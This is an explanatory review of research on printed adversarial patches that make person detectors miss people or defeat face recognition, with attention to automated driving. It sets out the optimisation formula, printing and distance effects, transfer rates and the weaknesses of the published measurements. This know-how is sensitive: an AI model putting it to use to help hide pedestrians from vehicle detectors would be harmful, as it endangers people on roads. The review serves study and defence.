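# Adversarial patches against person detectors and face recognition: evidence, motives and risks for automated driving

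## How cameras find people and recognise faces, and what a printed pattern changes

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern on card, cloth or a sticker, designed by a computer to make image-recognition software err. On a person's chest, it can cause a person detector, the software that marks where people are in an image, to miss the wearer. On or around the face, it can cause face recognition, which identifies a person by comparing their face with stored faces, to miss the right match or return a wrong one. A human onlooker can still see the wearer clearly.

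Two groups follow this work for nearly opposite reasons. One wants to avoid surveillance. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) object that face-recognition systems index, without consent, the photographs people post of themselves. They study altered photographs, not clothing, but the complaint about cameras in the street is much the same. The other group has to make vehicles safe. A car that brakes or steers by camera must find pedestrians, and in *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) give that dependence as their reason for studying patterns that defeat person detectors.

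The two concerns are linked because surveillance systems and automated cars can use similar software. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version of YOLO, the detector family that industry uses most for live video, and lists autonomous driving and surveillance among the uses of such detectors. A jumper bought to confuse a shop's camera might therefore, in principle, also confuse a car. How likely that is depends a good deal on what the software computes.

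### From picture to box

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) described the first YOLO detector, whose arithmetic is still the easiest to follow. The software divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and proposes two boxes for each cell. This gives 98 candidate boxes per picture, most of which contain no object. The software gives each box a number for how likely it is to hold some object and fit it well. It also gives each cell class probabilities, which estimate how likely an object in that cell is to be a person, a dog or a chair, if there is one. To get a box's score for "person", the software multiplies the box's number by its cell's probability for "person".

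The detector then discards every box that scores below a set confidence threshold. The remaining boxes often include several around the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the best-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it. Jocher and colleagues note that most detectors built on convolutional networks (the older and still very common design) need this step. YOLO26 does not use it by default. Its training favours a single box per object, and it outputs at most 300 boxes per image.

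A detector might give its best box around a pedestrian in plain view a score of 0.9 for containing an object and 0.9 for that object being a person. It multiplies the two scores, and because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is above its threshold of 0.5, it keeps the box. If she then puts on a coat whose pattern lowers the first score to 0.4 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the detector drops the box. Her head, arms and legs are all still visible, and any human viewer would spot her at once, but the output for that frame contains no person and no record of the dropped box.

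The pattern only had to push the score below the threshold of 0.5. In this example, lowering the first number to 0.55 would have been enough, since 0.55 × 0.9 is 0.495. The threshold is itself a choice. At 0.3, the detector would have kept the pedestrian's box, but also more boxes around bins and posters. Missing a person in one frame also matters less in video, where a tracker, software that links detections from frame to frame, can keep track of the person through a short gap.

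Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes a written request ("find the person") and writes out the coordinates of a box without relying on scores. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) computed a separate patch for each of eleven models (six detectors and five small vision-language models) and sorted the failures by the model's output. On YOLO11s, a conventional detector, the patch succeeded on 78.3% of the pictures they counted, and in nearly all of those no acceptable box appeared. On Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, its patch succeeded on 20.1%, and in all of those the model still produced a box, but in the wrong place. The term "hiding" therefore fits detectors with a threshold but is slightly misleading for some of their possible successors.

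### From face to name

Face recognition runs in more stages. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, distinguish one-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks its owner's face, from one-to-many comparison, where the software searches for a face in a collection. Both start with the same steps. A face detector finds the face. The software then aligns it by locating a few landmarks, typically five around the eyes, nose and mouth, turning and scaling the picture until they sit in standard positions, and cutting out a small square. Schroff and colleagues (2015) raised the accuracy of their recogniser, *FaceNet*, from 98.87% to 99.63% by adding alignment.

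A neural network then turns the square into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. The network has been trained to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The software then compares the new list with those on file. In *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026), a system for recognising faces from the side, it computes the cosine similarity between the new list and every stored one (1 means that two lists point in the same direction) and checks whether the highest value is above a threshold of 0.5. *FaceNet* used distance instead of similarity, so a match meant a value under the threshold.

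Operators set this threshold very differently. Two surveillance systems from the summer of 2026 both use ArcFace face networks, but *City Sentinel* (2026) has a match threshold of 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, has one of 0.72. If a pattern on somebody's face lowered the similarity to their stored picture to 0.5, *City Sentinel* would still identify them, but *Drishti* would treat them as a stranger.

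A stricter threshold makes face recognition software miss more true matches, but good software still misses few. The four commercial algorithms in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) missed 1% of true pairs or fewer at every setting, from one false match in 1,000 comparisons to one in 1,000,000. In one-to-one tests by NIST, the US standards agency, an entry ranked slightly above the middle of more than 350 missed 1.08% of true pairs at the one-in-a-million setting, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. A pattern meant to defeat face recognition therefore has to work against software that correctly matches about 99% of true pairs in ordinary pictures.

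NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of one-to-many search: identification, where the software applies a threshold, and investigation, where it applies none and returns a list of candidates. If a person's similarity score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, below the threshold, an identification search will miss them, but an investigation may still list them first if nobody else's stored face scores higher.

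### Hiding, dodging and impersonation

A hiding attack makes the software miss a person or object that is present. Dodging means not being matched to one's own face, and impersonation means being matched to someone else's. Parlayıcı and colleagues count a dodge as successful when the similarity to oneself falls below the threshold, and an impersonation as successful when the similarity to the other person rises above it.

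A face altered to pass for somebody else can still be recognised as its owner. In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024), Zhou and colleagues found that when the attacker had no access to the recogniser, most of the altered faces that succeeded as impersonations (matching another person) failed as dodges (not matching their owner). The software makes the two comparisons separately, so with a threshold of 0.5 a face can match both a stranger at 0.55 and its owner at 0.6. Protecting privacy requires a successful dodge. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) also objects to impersonation on ethical grounds, because letting users choose whom the software takes them for invites abuse.

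Hiding a body and defeating a face match are different problems, because they involve different programs that work on different parts of the picture. A print on a shirt does not change the pixels of the face, so a system that runs its face detector on the whole frame, as *City Sentinel* does, can still identify a person whom a person detector has missed. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* crops faces from boxes that a YOLO detector has already drawn, so a person without a box never reaches the comparison. Spectacles or make-up that spoil a face match do not change the rest of the figure. An automated car needs to detect people but not identify them, so the hiding attack is the one that matters for traffic.

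### The attack in one formula

The idea of the adversarial patch comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, names theirs as the first such attack, alongside a concurrent one that worked only on digital images. Earlier attacks had mostly changed every pixel of one particular picture by an amount too small for people to notice. Brown and colleagues instead computed a conspicuous round sticker to work in any scene, printed it, and laid it on a table next to a banana. The software had reported "banana" with 97% confidence before they added the sticker, and reported "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards.

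That software was a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture. Brown and colleagues suspected that their sticker worked by being more conspicuous to the network than any real object, and they expected that a detector, which labels each region separately, would find a toaster where the sticker was and report everything else correctly. To hide a person, the pattern has to be computed for a different goal, which is to lower the score of the person who carries it. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set the problem up in that way, and later work has largely kept their form:

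P̂ = the pattern P that minimises  E[ s(A(P, x, t)) ] + α·N(P) + β·V(P)

Here x is a picture of a person, and t is a set of small random changes to the pattern's size, angle and brightness. A(P, x, t) is the picture after the computer has pasted the changed pattern onto the person, and s is the highest score the detector gives that picture. The highest score is used because several candidate boxes surround each person, and one high-scoring box is enough for a detection. E stands for the average over many pictures and many random changes. N(P) grows when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot produce, and V(P) grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which penalises fine noise. The weights α and β set how much these two penalties count. The computer starts from an arbitrary pattern and alters it step by step to lower the total, while the detector stays unchanged.

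The averaging lets a patch work in more than one photograph. Athalye and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), after other researchers found that existing altered images stopped working when the angle or viewpoint changed. Wang and colleagues point out that a pattern with a good average can still fail in individual frames. This is a weakness because someone walking past a camera appears in many frames.

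### What printing, folds and distance take away

The formula is computed entirely in software, but a physical pattern is printed on cloth and captured by a camera before the detector processes it. According to *AdvScene* (2026), the pattern has to withstand changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance, as well as printing artefacts and sensor noise. The random changes in the formula roughly imitate some of these effects.

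A printed pattern loses detail with distance. If a person 1.75 metres tall fills 700 pixels from head to foot, a pattern 40 centimetres wide on their body is 160 pixels wide. From ten times as far away it is 16 pixels wide, and its detail blurs into a few patches of colour. In the physical trials of *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), the effect was strongest between 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera. That is close for a doorway camera, and results at that range don't show what a car would detect in time to stop.

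The basic formula treats the pattern as a flat square, but cloth folds, and a moving body bends the print and covers parts of it with an arm. When Wang and colleagues left body movement out of their calculation, their success rate in simulated scenes dropped by 25 percentage points.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared a printed patch with its digital copy. They set up an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person, and added a patch that suppresses detections of nearby objects. They then varied the patch's angle and the lighting, and repeated each change digitally. The printed patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but not when rotated more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a crooked painting. Overexposure stopped it from working at all, while the digital copy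 worked at every brightness. Under coloured light, the detector's average precision (a summary of how many objects it finds and how often it is right, with 1 as a perfect result) was 0.4 in the real room and 0.14 in the best digital imitation, so the simulation made the patch look far more harmful than it was. The study used one static scene and older detectors, so the numbers will not carry over to a pedestrian on a pavement. The overestimate is still a reason to be careful with results tested only on a computer, which make up a large share of those published.

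### Access, transfer and the success rate

The computer needs access to the detector's inner workings to calculate in which direction to alter the pattern. Attacks with this access are called white-box, and those without it are called black-box. Black-box attackers usually compute the pattern on software they do have and hope that it also works on the target. Kilany and Mahfouz call a pattern's ability to work on other software transferability, and it determines whether a pattern made in a laboratory will work against a camera whose software is secret.

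Brown and colleagues tested transfer by computing one patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. It did far better there than the control, a plain picture of a toaster. On a phone app by another company, the printed patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the image. More recently, Wang and colleagues computed a pattern on the detector YOLOv5, where it succeeded in 85% of cases in simulated driving scenes. The same pattern succeeded in 79% of cases on the related YOLOv8, 36% on RT-DETR, which has a different internal design, and 19% on a large vision-language model. Success also varied with the scenes used. Against YOLOv5, their method reached 97% on one collection of driving scenes and 60% on another.

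A pattern's effect also depends on the age of the detector it was computed against. Liang and colleagues' test pictures include 41 photographs of people in shirts with patterns that earlier researchers had computed against older detectors. The eleven current models found the person in 95% to 100% of these photographs.

All of these percentages are attack success rates, the share of images or frames in which the attack has its intended effect. Each study defines that effect for itself. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), an attack fully succeeds if the detector draws no box for the person, and partially succeeds if the box covers less than half of the person. In *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, an attack succeeds if the detector makes a false detection at the patch's location with a confidence above 0.30, so it can succeed even when the detector finds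 every person in the picture.

The measured effect of a pattern depends on the baseline, because detectors miss some people anyway, and any square of cardboard held in front of the chest makes them miss a few more. In tests by Thys and colleagues, the detector found 100% of the people in the untouched pictures, because the team had treated the detector's own output on those pictures as the truth. It found 87% behind a square of random noise and 26% behind the computed pattern. The pattern therefore hid 74% of the people compared with the untouched pictures. Compared with the noise square, it lowered detection by 61 percentage points, which is about 70% of the people the detector could still find behind the noise.

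Liang and colleagues use that last way of counting, with a grey square as the control, arguing that the plain rate includes misses that any object of the same size would have caused. In *DAP* (2023), a study of patterned T-shirts by Guesmi and colleagues, the man wearing the shirt covered the print with his hand for the baseline. This keeps the room, light and shirt constant but puts an arm across his chest. The confidence threshold also affects the result, because with a higher threshold the pattern doesn't have to lower a person's score as much before the detector drops the box.

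Face recognition studies have a similar problem, because most tests published since 2022 feed whole photographs straight into the recogniser, while a working system first detects, aligns and crops the face. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested photographs with a standard protective alteration both ways. The photographs dodged a match 54.8% of the time when fed in whole, but 24.3% of the time when they first went through detection, alignment and cropping. The inherited match thresholds were meant to give a false-match rate of 1%, but on whole photographs they gave rates between 2.3% and 5.4%. A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier, and most of the headline results in this literature are for impersonation.

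## The first experiments on person detectors

Before 2019, researchers who tried to hide a physical object from a detector mostly chose stop signs. Stop signs are easy targets because they are all flat red octagons and an attacker can cover the whole sign with a pattern. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) reported success rates of 85.6% indoors and 72.5% outdoors for one such altered sign.

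People are harder to hide because they differ in build, clothing and pose, and a print on the chest leaves the head, arms and legs in view. Between 2019 and 2022, four teams showed that a printed pattern can still make a detector miss a person. The first team used a flat board. The others addressed folds in cloth, a wider range of detectors, and cameras that view the wearer from the side.

### A board in front of the chest

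*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of ten years of this research, describes the attack by Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium as the first physical attack on person detection. They printed a pattern about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. They had full access to the detector they targeted, YOLOv2, the second version of YOLO.

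Thys and colleagues computed separate patterns to lower the detector's object score, its person score, or the product of the two. They digitally pasted each pattern onto the people in the 288 test pictures of Inria, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, and counted how many people the detector still found at a threshold of 0.4. The pattern designed to lower the object score worked best, cutting recall, the share of people found, to 26.46%. Recall was 39.31% with the pattern for the product and 77.58% with the pattern for the person score alone, not far below the 87% for random noise.

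The person score made a poor target because lowering it tends to make the detector relabel the wearer as something else. One pattern, computed to lower the product of the person and object scores, looked like a teddy bear, a class this copy of YOLOv2 had been trained on. Thys and colleagues expected such a pattern to work less well on a detector not trained on that class. A pattern that lowers the object score doesn't depend on any particular substitute class.

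The digital test favoured the attack because the computer put the pattern in the same place on each person as it had when computing the pattern, and randomly varied its size, angle and brightness in the same ways. Where the detector still found a person, the pattern was off-centre on the body.

The study gives no measurements for the printed board. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it, published some stills and a demonstration video, and wrote that the patch "seems to work quite well" if the holder keeps it in the right position. They did not report how many people or frames they filmed, from what distance, or how well a plain board of the same size would have worked. They also noted, again without figures, that their patterns transferred poorly to detectors of a very different design. The public saw the unmeasured demonstration, because the design quickly went viral on YouTube and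 social media, according to Quartz in *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras*.

### Cloth that folds

Thys and colleagues ended by suggesting that a good simulation of clothing could make it possible to achieve the same effect with a T-shirt. Six months later, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) described such a shirt in *Evading Real-Time Person Detectors by Adversarial T-shirt*. The Leuven method had worked poorly on fabric. When they used it to compute a pattern from their own footage and printed the pattern on a shirt, YOLOv2 missed the walking wearer in only 18% of frames.

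Random changes of size and angle do not imitate creases, so Xu and colleagues measured how a shirt creases on a moving body. They filmed people walking in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked the corners of the squares. To work out how the cloth between the corners had moved, they used a thin plate spline, a standard formula for smooth warping:

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖pᵢ − p‖),  with U(r) = r² log r

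Here Δ(p) is how far the point p, at position (x, y) on the print, moves across or up the picture between two frames, and the pᵢ are the checkerboard corners. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole print evenly. Each term in the sum adds a local bend around one corner, and the computer fits the weights so that the formula matches the corners' movement on film. The team then added these measured warps to the random changes over which the computer averages. The formula only moves the print within the picture, so it does not darken the inside of a fold or hide part of the cloth behind an arm.

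In the first version of the paper, omitting this step lowered the digital success rate against YOLOv2 from 79% to 52%. Against Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the picture and then labels them, the rate fell from 65% to 36%.

The 2020 conference version, *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, gives the final results. For the digital test, the team pasted the pattern onto the shirts in 10 videos (534 frames) filmed in the same places as the footage used to compute it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 74% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 61%. For the physical test, they filmed 24 new videos (928 frames), some in new places, of two or three people walking, one of them in the printed shirt. The miss rates fell to 57% for YOLOv2 and 47% for Faster R-CNN. As a control, the team checked that both detectors found people in ordinary clothes more than 97%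 of the time at the same threshold.

That threshold was 0.7, which favours the shirt more than the 0.4 of the Leuven study would have done.

Press reports gave differing figures for this shirt because the paper has two versions. The first gives success rates of 79% in digital tests and 63% in filmed tests, the latter from only 10 videos. VentureBeat printed both figures in *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt*, and Northeastern University wrote "more than 60 percent" in *This T-shirt could make you invisible to deep neural networks*. Quartz gave 57% near the top of its article and 63% further down. The second version's lower figures rest on more footage, so they are the ones to use.

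Even 57% is easy to misread, because it is an average over frames. Suppose a camera raises an alarm as soon as the detector finds a person in any one frame. If the frames were independent, the wearer would have a probability of 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%, of going undetected for ten frames, which is less than half a second of ordinary video. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real chance is higher, but it can't be calculated from the average alone. A shirt could score 57% by hiding its wearer for the whole of some walks, or by making the detection box flicker on and off.

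The digital test also did not reliably predict which pattern would work best in print. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues describe a variant that reached 82% digitally, better than the final shirt, but only 51% on film. A pattern made for one detector rarely fooled the other, with a success rate of about 10% in the first version's digital tests. A single pattern computed against both detectors reached 65% on YOLOv2 and 60% on Faster R-CNN, but an attacker would have to know both detectors in advance.

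*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) also addresses this problem, and includes wrinkles, body curvature, viewing angle and covered parts of the print in the computation. The success rate against YOLOv2 was 86.56% in digital tests. In filmed tests with real clothes, it was up to 100% for a person standing still and up to 77% for a person in motion. The figures from the filmed tests are best cases, but they too show that the wearer is harder to hide when moving.

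### More detectors and better controls

Wu and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Facebook released *Making an Invisibility Cloak* in the same month as the first version of the T-shirt paper. They were more interested in which detectors a given pattern works on than in making one shirt work. Using 10,000 photographs, they computed patterns against several versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, then tested them on those detectors and on others they had not used to compute the patterns.

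In digital tests, the pattern computed for YOLOv2 lowered that detector's average precision for people from 0.64 to 0.11. The same pattern lowered average precision from 0.82 to 0.22 on one version of Faster R-CNN. The team also pasted a plain grey rectangle over each person, which lowered average precision to 0.48 on YOLOv2 and 0.50 on that version of Faster R-CNN. Covering the torso therefore accounted for about 30% of the drop on YOLOv2 and more than half of it on Faster R-CNN.

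A pattern computed to hide people also made buses harder to detect. When Wu and colleagues pasted it onto buses, average precision for buses fell from 0.83 to 0.14, while the grey rectangle reduced it to 0.27. This fits the finding from Leuven that the general object score is the weak point.

For the physical tests, the team took 630 photographs at 15 places, with a person holding one of ten posters or, as a control, none. Several posters were also controls: a white sheet, a crop from a Seurat painting that resembles the YOLOv2 pattern in style, and the YOLOv2 pattern upside down. The upside-down poster is an especially good control because it has the same colours and shapes as the upright one and covers the same area. It worked poorly, which suggests that the effect depends on how the pattern is arranged and that a busy print alone is not enough.

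All the patterns were less effective when printed. The version of Faster R-CNN whose average precision had collapsed in the digital test now did only slightly worse than usual. The detector most vulnerable to the posters was FCOS, which has a different design and which the team had never used to compute a pattern.

To find out why printed patterns worked less well than digital ones, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls. They printed photographs of people, laid small printed patterns on top and photographed the result, which removed the effects of cloth and pose. The dolls did only slightly better than the posters. The team concluded that the main loss probably comes from the camera's image processing, compression and limited resolution. If they are right, a better model of cloth can recover only part of the difference between digital and physical results.

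The researchers then printed the patterns on clothes. They photographed one person wearing eight printed tops at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. With control photographs in unpatterned clothes, this made 360 pictures. Tops with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2 but did not work well against the other detectors. FCOS, which had been very vulnerable to the posters, resisted the tops well, possibly because they look more like the clothing in its training pictures.

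The figure of one half is rough because each top appears in only 40 photographs. Even if all 40 were independent, chance could move a result of 20 out of 40 by about 15 percentage points either way. Average precision made the tops look more effective than the success rate did, because a detector that found the wearer often drew several partial boxes. These boxes lower its average precision, but an operator would still get an alarm.

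The two American teams disagree about thin plate splines. Wu and colleagues used them to imitate crumpled fabric and found that they made the pattern worse. They thought the splines made the computation harder, since the pattern was already weaker in digital tests. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues crumpled the pattern at random, whereas Xu and colleagues used warps measured on a walking person, but neither team tried the other's method, so this is a guess.

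The University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak* (2019), a web page about the project, presents the pullover like an item in a clothing catalogue and says it evades most common detectors. In the team's own photographs, the pullover evaded one detector about half the time and worked poorly against the rest.

### A camera at the side

A single print on the chest works only while it faces the camera. When the wearer turns, the camera sees only a distorted part of the print, which may not fool the detector. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. Covering the garment with copies of the same patch does not fully solve it, because the camera may then see parts of adjacent copies instead of one complete patch. In a digital test, the complete Leuven pattern lowered the average precision of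 YOLOv2 from 1 to 0.352, while pieces cut at random from a tiled version lowered it only to 0.827.

Hu and colleagues instead computed a texture designed to work wherever it is cut. It consists of a repeating tile whose opposite edges match, as in wallpaper, so that copies join seamlessly. The computer repeatedly cut pieces from random positions, including across the joins, and adjusted the texture until such pieces lowered the detector's scores. Random pieces of the finished texture reduced average precision to 0.362, almost as low as with the complete Leuven patch. With a texture of random colours, it was 0.963.

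The team had the texture printed on polyester, which a tailor made into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Two men and one woman, aged 21 to 26, wore the clothes and turned slowly through a full circle two metres from a camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick path outdoors. This gave 192 frames per garment. An attack counted as successful if no box above the threshold matched the person well. The team averaged the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so their figures depend less on the choice of a single threshold than those of Xu and colleagues.

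Over the whole turn, the T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 74.3% of frames, while a shirt in random colours did so in 8.7%. The T-shirt's success rate was close to 100% from straight ahead and from behind, but lower from the side, where less of the print is visible. The amount of visible cloth also explains why a dress reached 89.3% and a skirt 28.7%.

The effect weakened quickly with distance. The success rate of the YOLOv2 T-shirt fell from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at 7 metres, which is still close for a street camera.

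Hu and colleagues copied the older patterns from the published papers and filmed them in the same way. Over a full turn, they measured an average precision for YOLOv2 of 0.995 with the Leuven pattern and 1.000 with the one by Xu and colleagues, compared with 0.359 with the new texture. These numbers make the older patterns look weaker than they were, because average precision covers all thresholds, and a person detected with a very low score can still count as found. Measured by the success rate, both older patterns had an effect when the wearer faced the camera but lost it as the wearer turned.

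The team also tested each T-shirt on detectors they had not used to compute its pattern. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the shirt hid its wearer from the detector.

| Shirt computed for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet | Cascade Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 45.3 | 0.9 |
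| Faster R-CNN | 61.7 | 23.7 | 93.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 | 69.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7 | 35.9 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 57.5 |

A T-shirt that hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in three frames out of four did so in none with Faster R-CNN. Shirts computed for Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which are closely related detectors, transferred much better. In the earlier digital tests by Wu and colleagues, however, patterns computed for YOLO worked well on Faster R-CNN, while those computed for Faster R-CNN were less effective against YOLO. Nobody could therefore have predicted from that study which of these shirts would work on an unfamiliar detector.

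### Few wearers and familiar software

The computed patterns themselves almost certainly cause missed detections. In the control tests, an upside-down copy and a shirt in random colours caused far fewer, and the detectors almost always found people in ordinary clothes. It is much less certain how often an ordinary camera would miss a stranger wearing a shirt with a computed pattern.

One reason is the small number of wearers. Wu and colleagues photographed one person in the printed tops, Hu and colleagues filmed three, and Xu and colleagues brought in five new people for additional tests. Detectors find some people more easily than others, so with three wearers, one unusual person can shift the average a lot. The large numbers of frames do not make up for this, because frames of the same person in the same place nearly repeat each other. Hu and colleagues' 192 frames per garment come from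 six videos.

All four teams also computed their patterns for public detectors that they had full access to. Modas and colleagues call such conditions unrealistic, since an attacker may not know what software a system uses. Toon Goedemé of the Leuven team told Quartz that one could derive similar patterns for Amazon's or Microsoft's detection software, but none of the four teams tried this in their studies.

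An operator can also change the software, though ordinary retraining may not help. When Wu and colleagues trained a copy of YOLOv2 from scratch, the pattern computed for the original worked just as well on the copy. Heikki Huttunen, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Tampere, told Quartz that the operator could instead collect pictures of people in the shirts, label the people by hand and retrain the detector on those pictures. He thought this would take a few days at most, but pointed out that an attacker with access to the new version could then compute a new pattern.

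Finally, the teams chose the test conditions, sometimes to suit the pattern. YOLOv3 detects large, medium and small objects in three separate branches, and Hu and colleagues found that their texture probably acted mainly on the branch for medium objects. The people in their videos were the wrong size for that branch, so the team halved the size of the frames before running the detector. The 70.1% for YOLOv3 in the table depends on this adjustment, which a camera operator would not make to help the wearer. In 2026, other researchers re-tested several of the early patterns on newer detectors and under conditions that the inventors had not chosen.

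None of the four experiments involved a vehicle. The Leuven team was thinking of an intruder hiding from a security camera. Modas and colleagues include the board in their survey of threats to automated vehicles but record no test of it in a driving setting. The studies counted missed detections in single pictures and frames. Researchers only later put the T-shirt into simulated traffic to see whether the car would stop.

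## Later re-tests with other detectors, distances and movement

Researchers who propose a new pattern usually test older ones alongside it, and most re-tests come from these comparisons. They cover patterns from different laboratories on the same detectors and pictures, which the inventors' own figures rarely do. But they have a built-in bias, because the team running the test wants the new pattern to perform best.

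### Fourteen older methods in driving scenes

Wang and colleagues compared their new method, MotionPatch, with 14 earlier ones. They rebuilt recorded street scenes as three-dimensional computer models from camera images and LiDAR data (distances measured with laser pulses), and placed animated pedestrians in them. They then computed one clothing pattern using many successive views of these moving pedestrians.

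The scenes came from Waymo, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, three collections of recordings for automated driving research. Against YOLOv5, the Leuven method of 2019 succeeded in 40.7% of cases on Waymo, 15.5% on nuScenes and 25.0% on Argoverse 2. MotionPatch reached 85.0%, 96.7% and 60.0%, respectively. Across the three collections and three detectors, MotionPatch averaged 72.9%, while the best older method, FABAttack from 2025, averaged 43.6%. The repeating texture that Hu and colleagues published in 2022 came next with 39.7%, ahead of ten later methods.

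Wang and colleagues ran the older methods themselves and may have got weaker results from them than the inventors would have. This is less likely for AdvReal, one of the least successful methods, because two of its inventors also worked on MotionPatch. However, the paper's figures for AdvReal are inconsistent. The text gives an average of 16.75%, while the nine figures in the table average 19.40%.

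The nuScenes result is also odd. MotionPatch did 12 percentage points better there than on Waymo, although the team had computed its pattern on Waymo scenes and 13 of the 14 older methods did worse on nuScenes. The paper doesn't explain why, or make clear whether the virtual pedestrians in the test differed from those used to compute the pattern. Its main tables don't include a plain garment, so they don't show how many people the detectors would have missed without an adversarial pattern.

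### Old patterns on new detectors

Wang and colleagues call this comparison white-box, which implies that they recomputed the older methods' patterns for each detector. A shirt with a 2019 design, however, has the original pattern, computed for a detector that is now many versions old.

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the original patterns that the inventors of seven older methods had released for YOLOv2. They put them on virtual pedestrians in pictures from roadside cameras. On YOLOv2, the Leuven pattern hid its wearer in 52.6% of cases and the T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues in 50.5%. Plain white, grey and random-noise patterns did so in 13% to 17%, so the old patterns still work on YOLOv2.

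The team then tried the patterns on small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, which date from 2023 to 2025. These detectors found between 92% and 97% of the people wearing the Leuven or T-shirt pattern. Current models also found nearly everyone in the photographs of older patterned shirts that Liang and colleagues collected. The few misses may have little to do with the patterns, since even a blank square causes some.

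The pattern that Huang and colleagues designed themselves, also for YOLOv2, transferred better than the older patterns to YOLOv8, which found 64% of its wearers, and YOLOv10, which found 67%. YOLOv12 found 92%, about as many as with the older patterns. The paper's figures for Faster R-CNN conflict. One table gives the new pattern a success rate of 79% against that detector, while the passage on transfer gives a range of 4% to 30% for patterns computed for YOLO detectors.

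Computing a new pattern with an old method can work better than reusing an old pattern. Wang and colleagues used the Leuven method to compute a pattern for YOLOv5, and it succeeded in 36% of cases on YOLOv8 and 46% on YOLO26, the most recent YOLO detector in their test. The two studies used different virtual people and scenes, so the new computation may not explain the whole difference. The results still suggest that a garment's pattern loses effectiveness against newer detectors faster than the method used to compute it.

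The patches transferred least well to four detectors based on vision-language models. MotionPatch averaged 29.2% in this test, compared with 14.6% for the best older method and 10.1% for the Leuven method. The test included only six older methods and omitted FABAttack, the strongest in the main comparison.

These transfer figures need checking. MotionPatch's pattern for YOLOv5 scored 68.96% on Faster R-CNN and 79.94% on Deformable DETR, a detector with a different internal design. The white-box table for Waymo lists the same two numbers, although the team should have computed a separate pattern for each detector in that test. Separate experiments are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both detectors. Either somebody copied the figures from one table to the other, or the white-box table reports transfer results for these two detectors.

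A pattern normally works best on the software it was computed for, but for three of the six older methods, the pattern for YOLOv5 did better against Faster R-CNN than the one listed as white-box, meaning computed for Faster R-CNN itself. T-SEA, a method from 2023, scored 41.9% in the transfer test and 21.5% in the white-box test. MotionPatch would probably still lead if the figures were corrected, but small differences between the other methods mean little.

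### One method, several results

T-SEA's measured success rate also varies widely between research teams. On nuScenes scenes, Wang and colleagues measured 4.7% for its YOLOv5 pattern. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 51.6% in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, also with a T-SEA pattern computed on YOLOv5 and tested on nuScenes pictures. They pasted the pattern flat onto pedestrians in photographs, so it always faced the camera, whereas Wang and colleagues put it on the clothes of virtual people who turned and walked behind obstacles. Both teams were comparing T-SEA, which neither had invented, with a new method of their own.

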